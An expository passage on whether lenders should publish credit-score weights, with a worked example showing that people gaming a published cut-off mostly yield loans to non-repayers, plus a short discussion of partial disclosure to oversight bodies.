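Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 500 would repay and 500 wouldn't, and the score is wrong about 20% of each group. The lender refuses 100 people who would have repaid and 400 who wouldn't. If it then publishes the score's weights, and everyone it refused is equally likely to find a way past the cut-off without becoming a better borrower, four of every five additional loans will go to people who won't repay. This happens even though the error rates are equal, because most of the people refused under a fairly accurate score wouldn't have repaid. If the score were no better than a coin toss, the lender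 would refuse 250 people from each group, and the additional loans would be split evenly between them.

The ratio would improve if good borrowers found it easier to raise their scores. In this example, they would have to be four times as likely to succeed to break even. A lender could reasonably cite these figures as a reason to withhold the weights of easily faked features, but not to withhold its error rates, which outsiders would need to do the calculation.

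An organization that uses a scoring model could publish some of its weights and show the rest to an oversight body. Cofone and Strandburg suggest such a split for cases where richer groups would be better at gaming. A library that scores borrowers, for example, could publish the points for late returns and new cards but keep the point for reminders secret. But borrowers would probably sign up for reminders anyway, so the library would do better to check that their phone numbers work.
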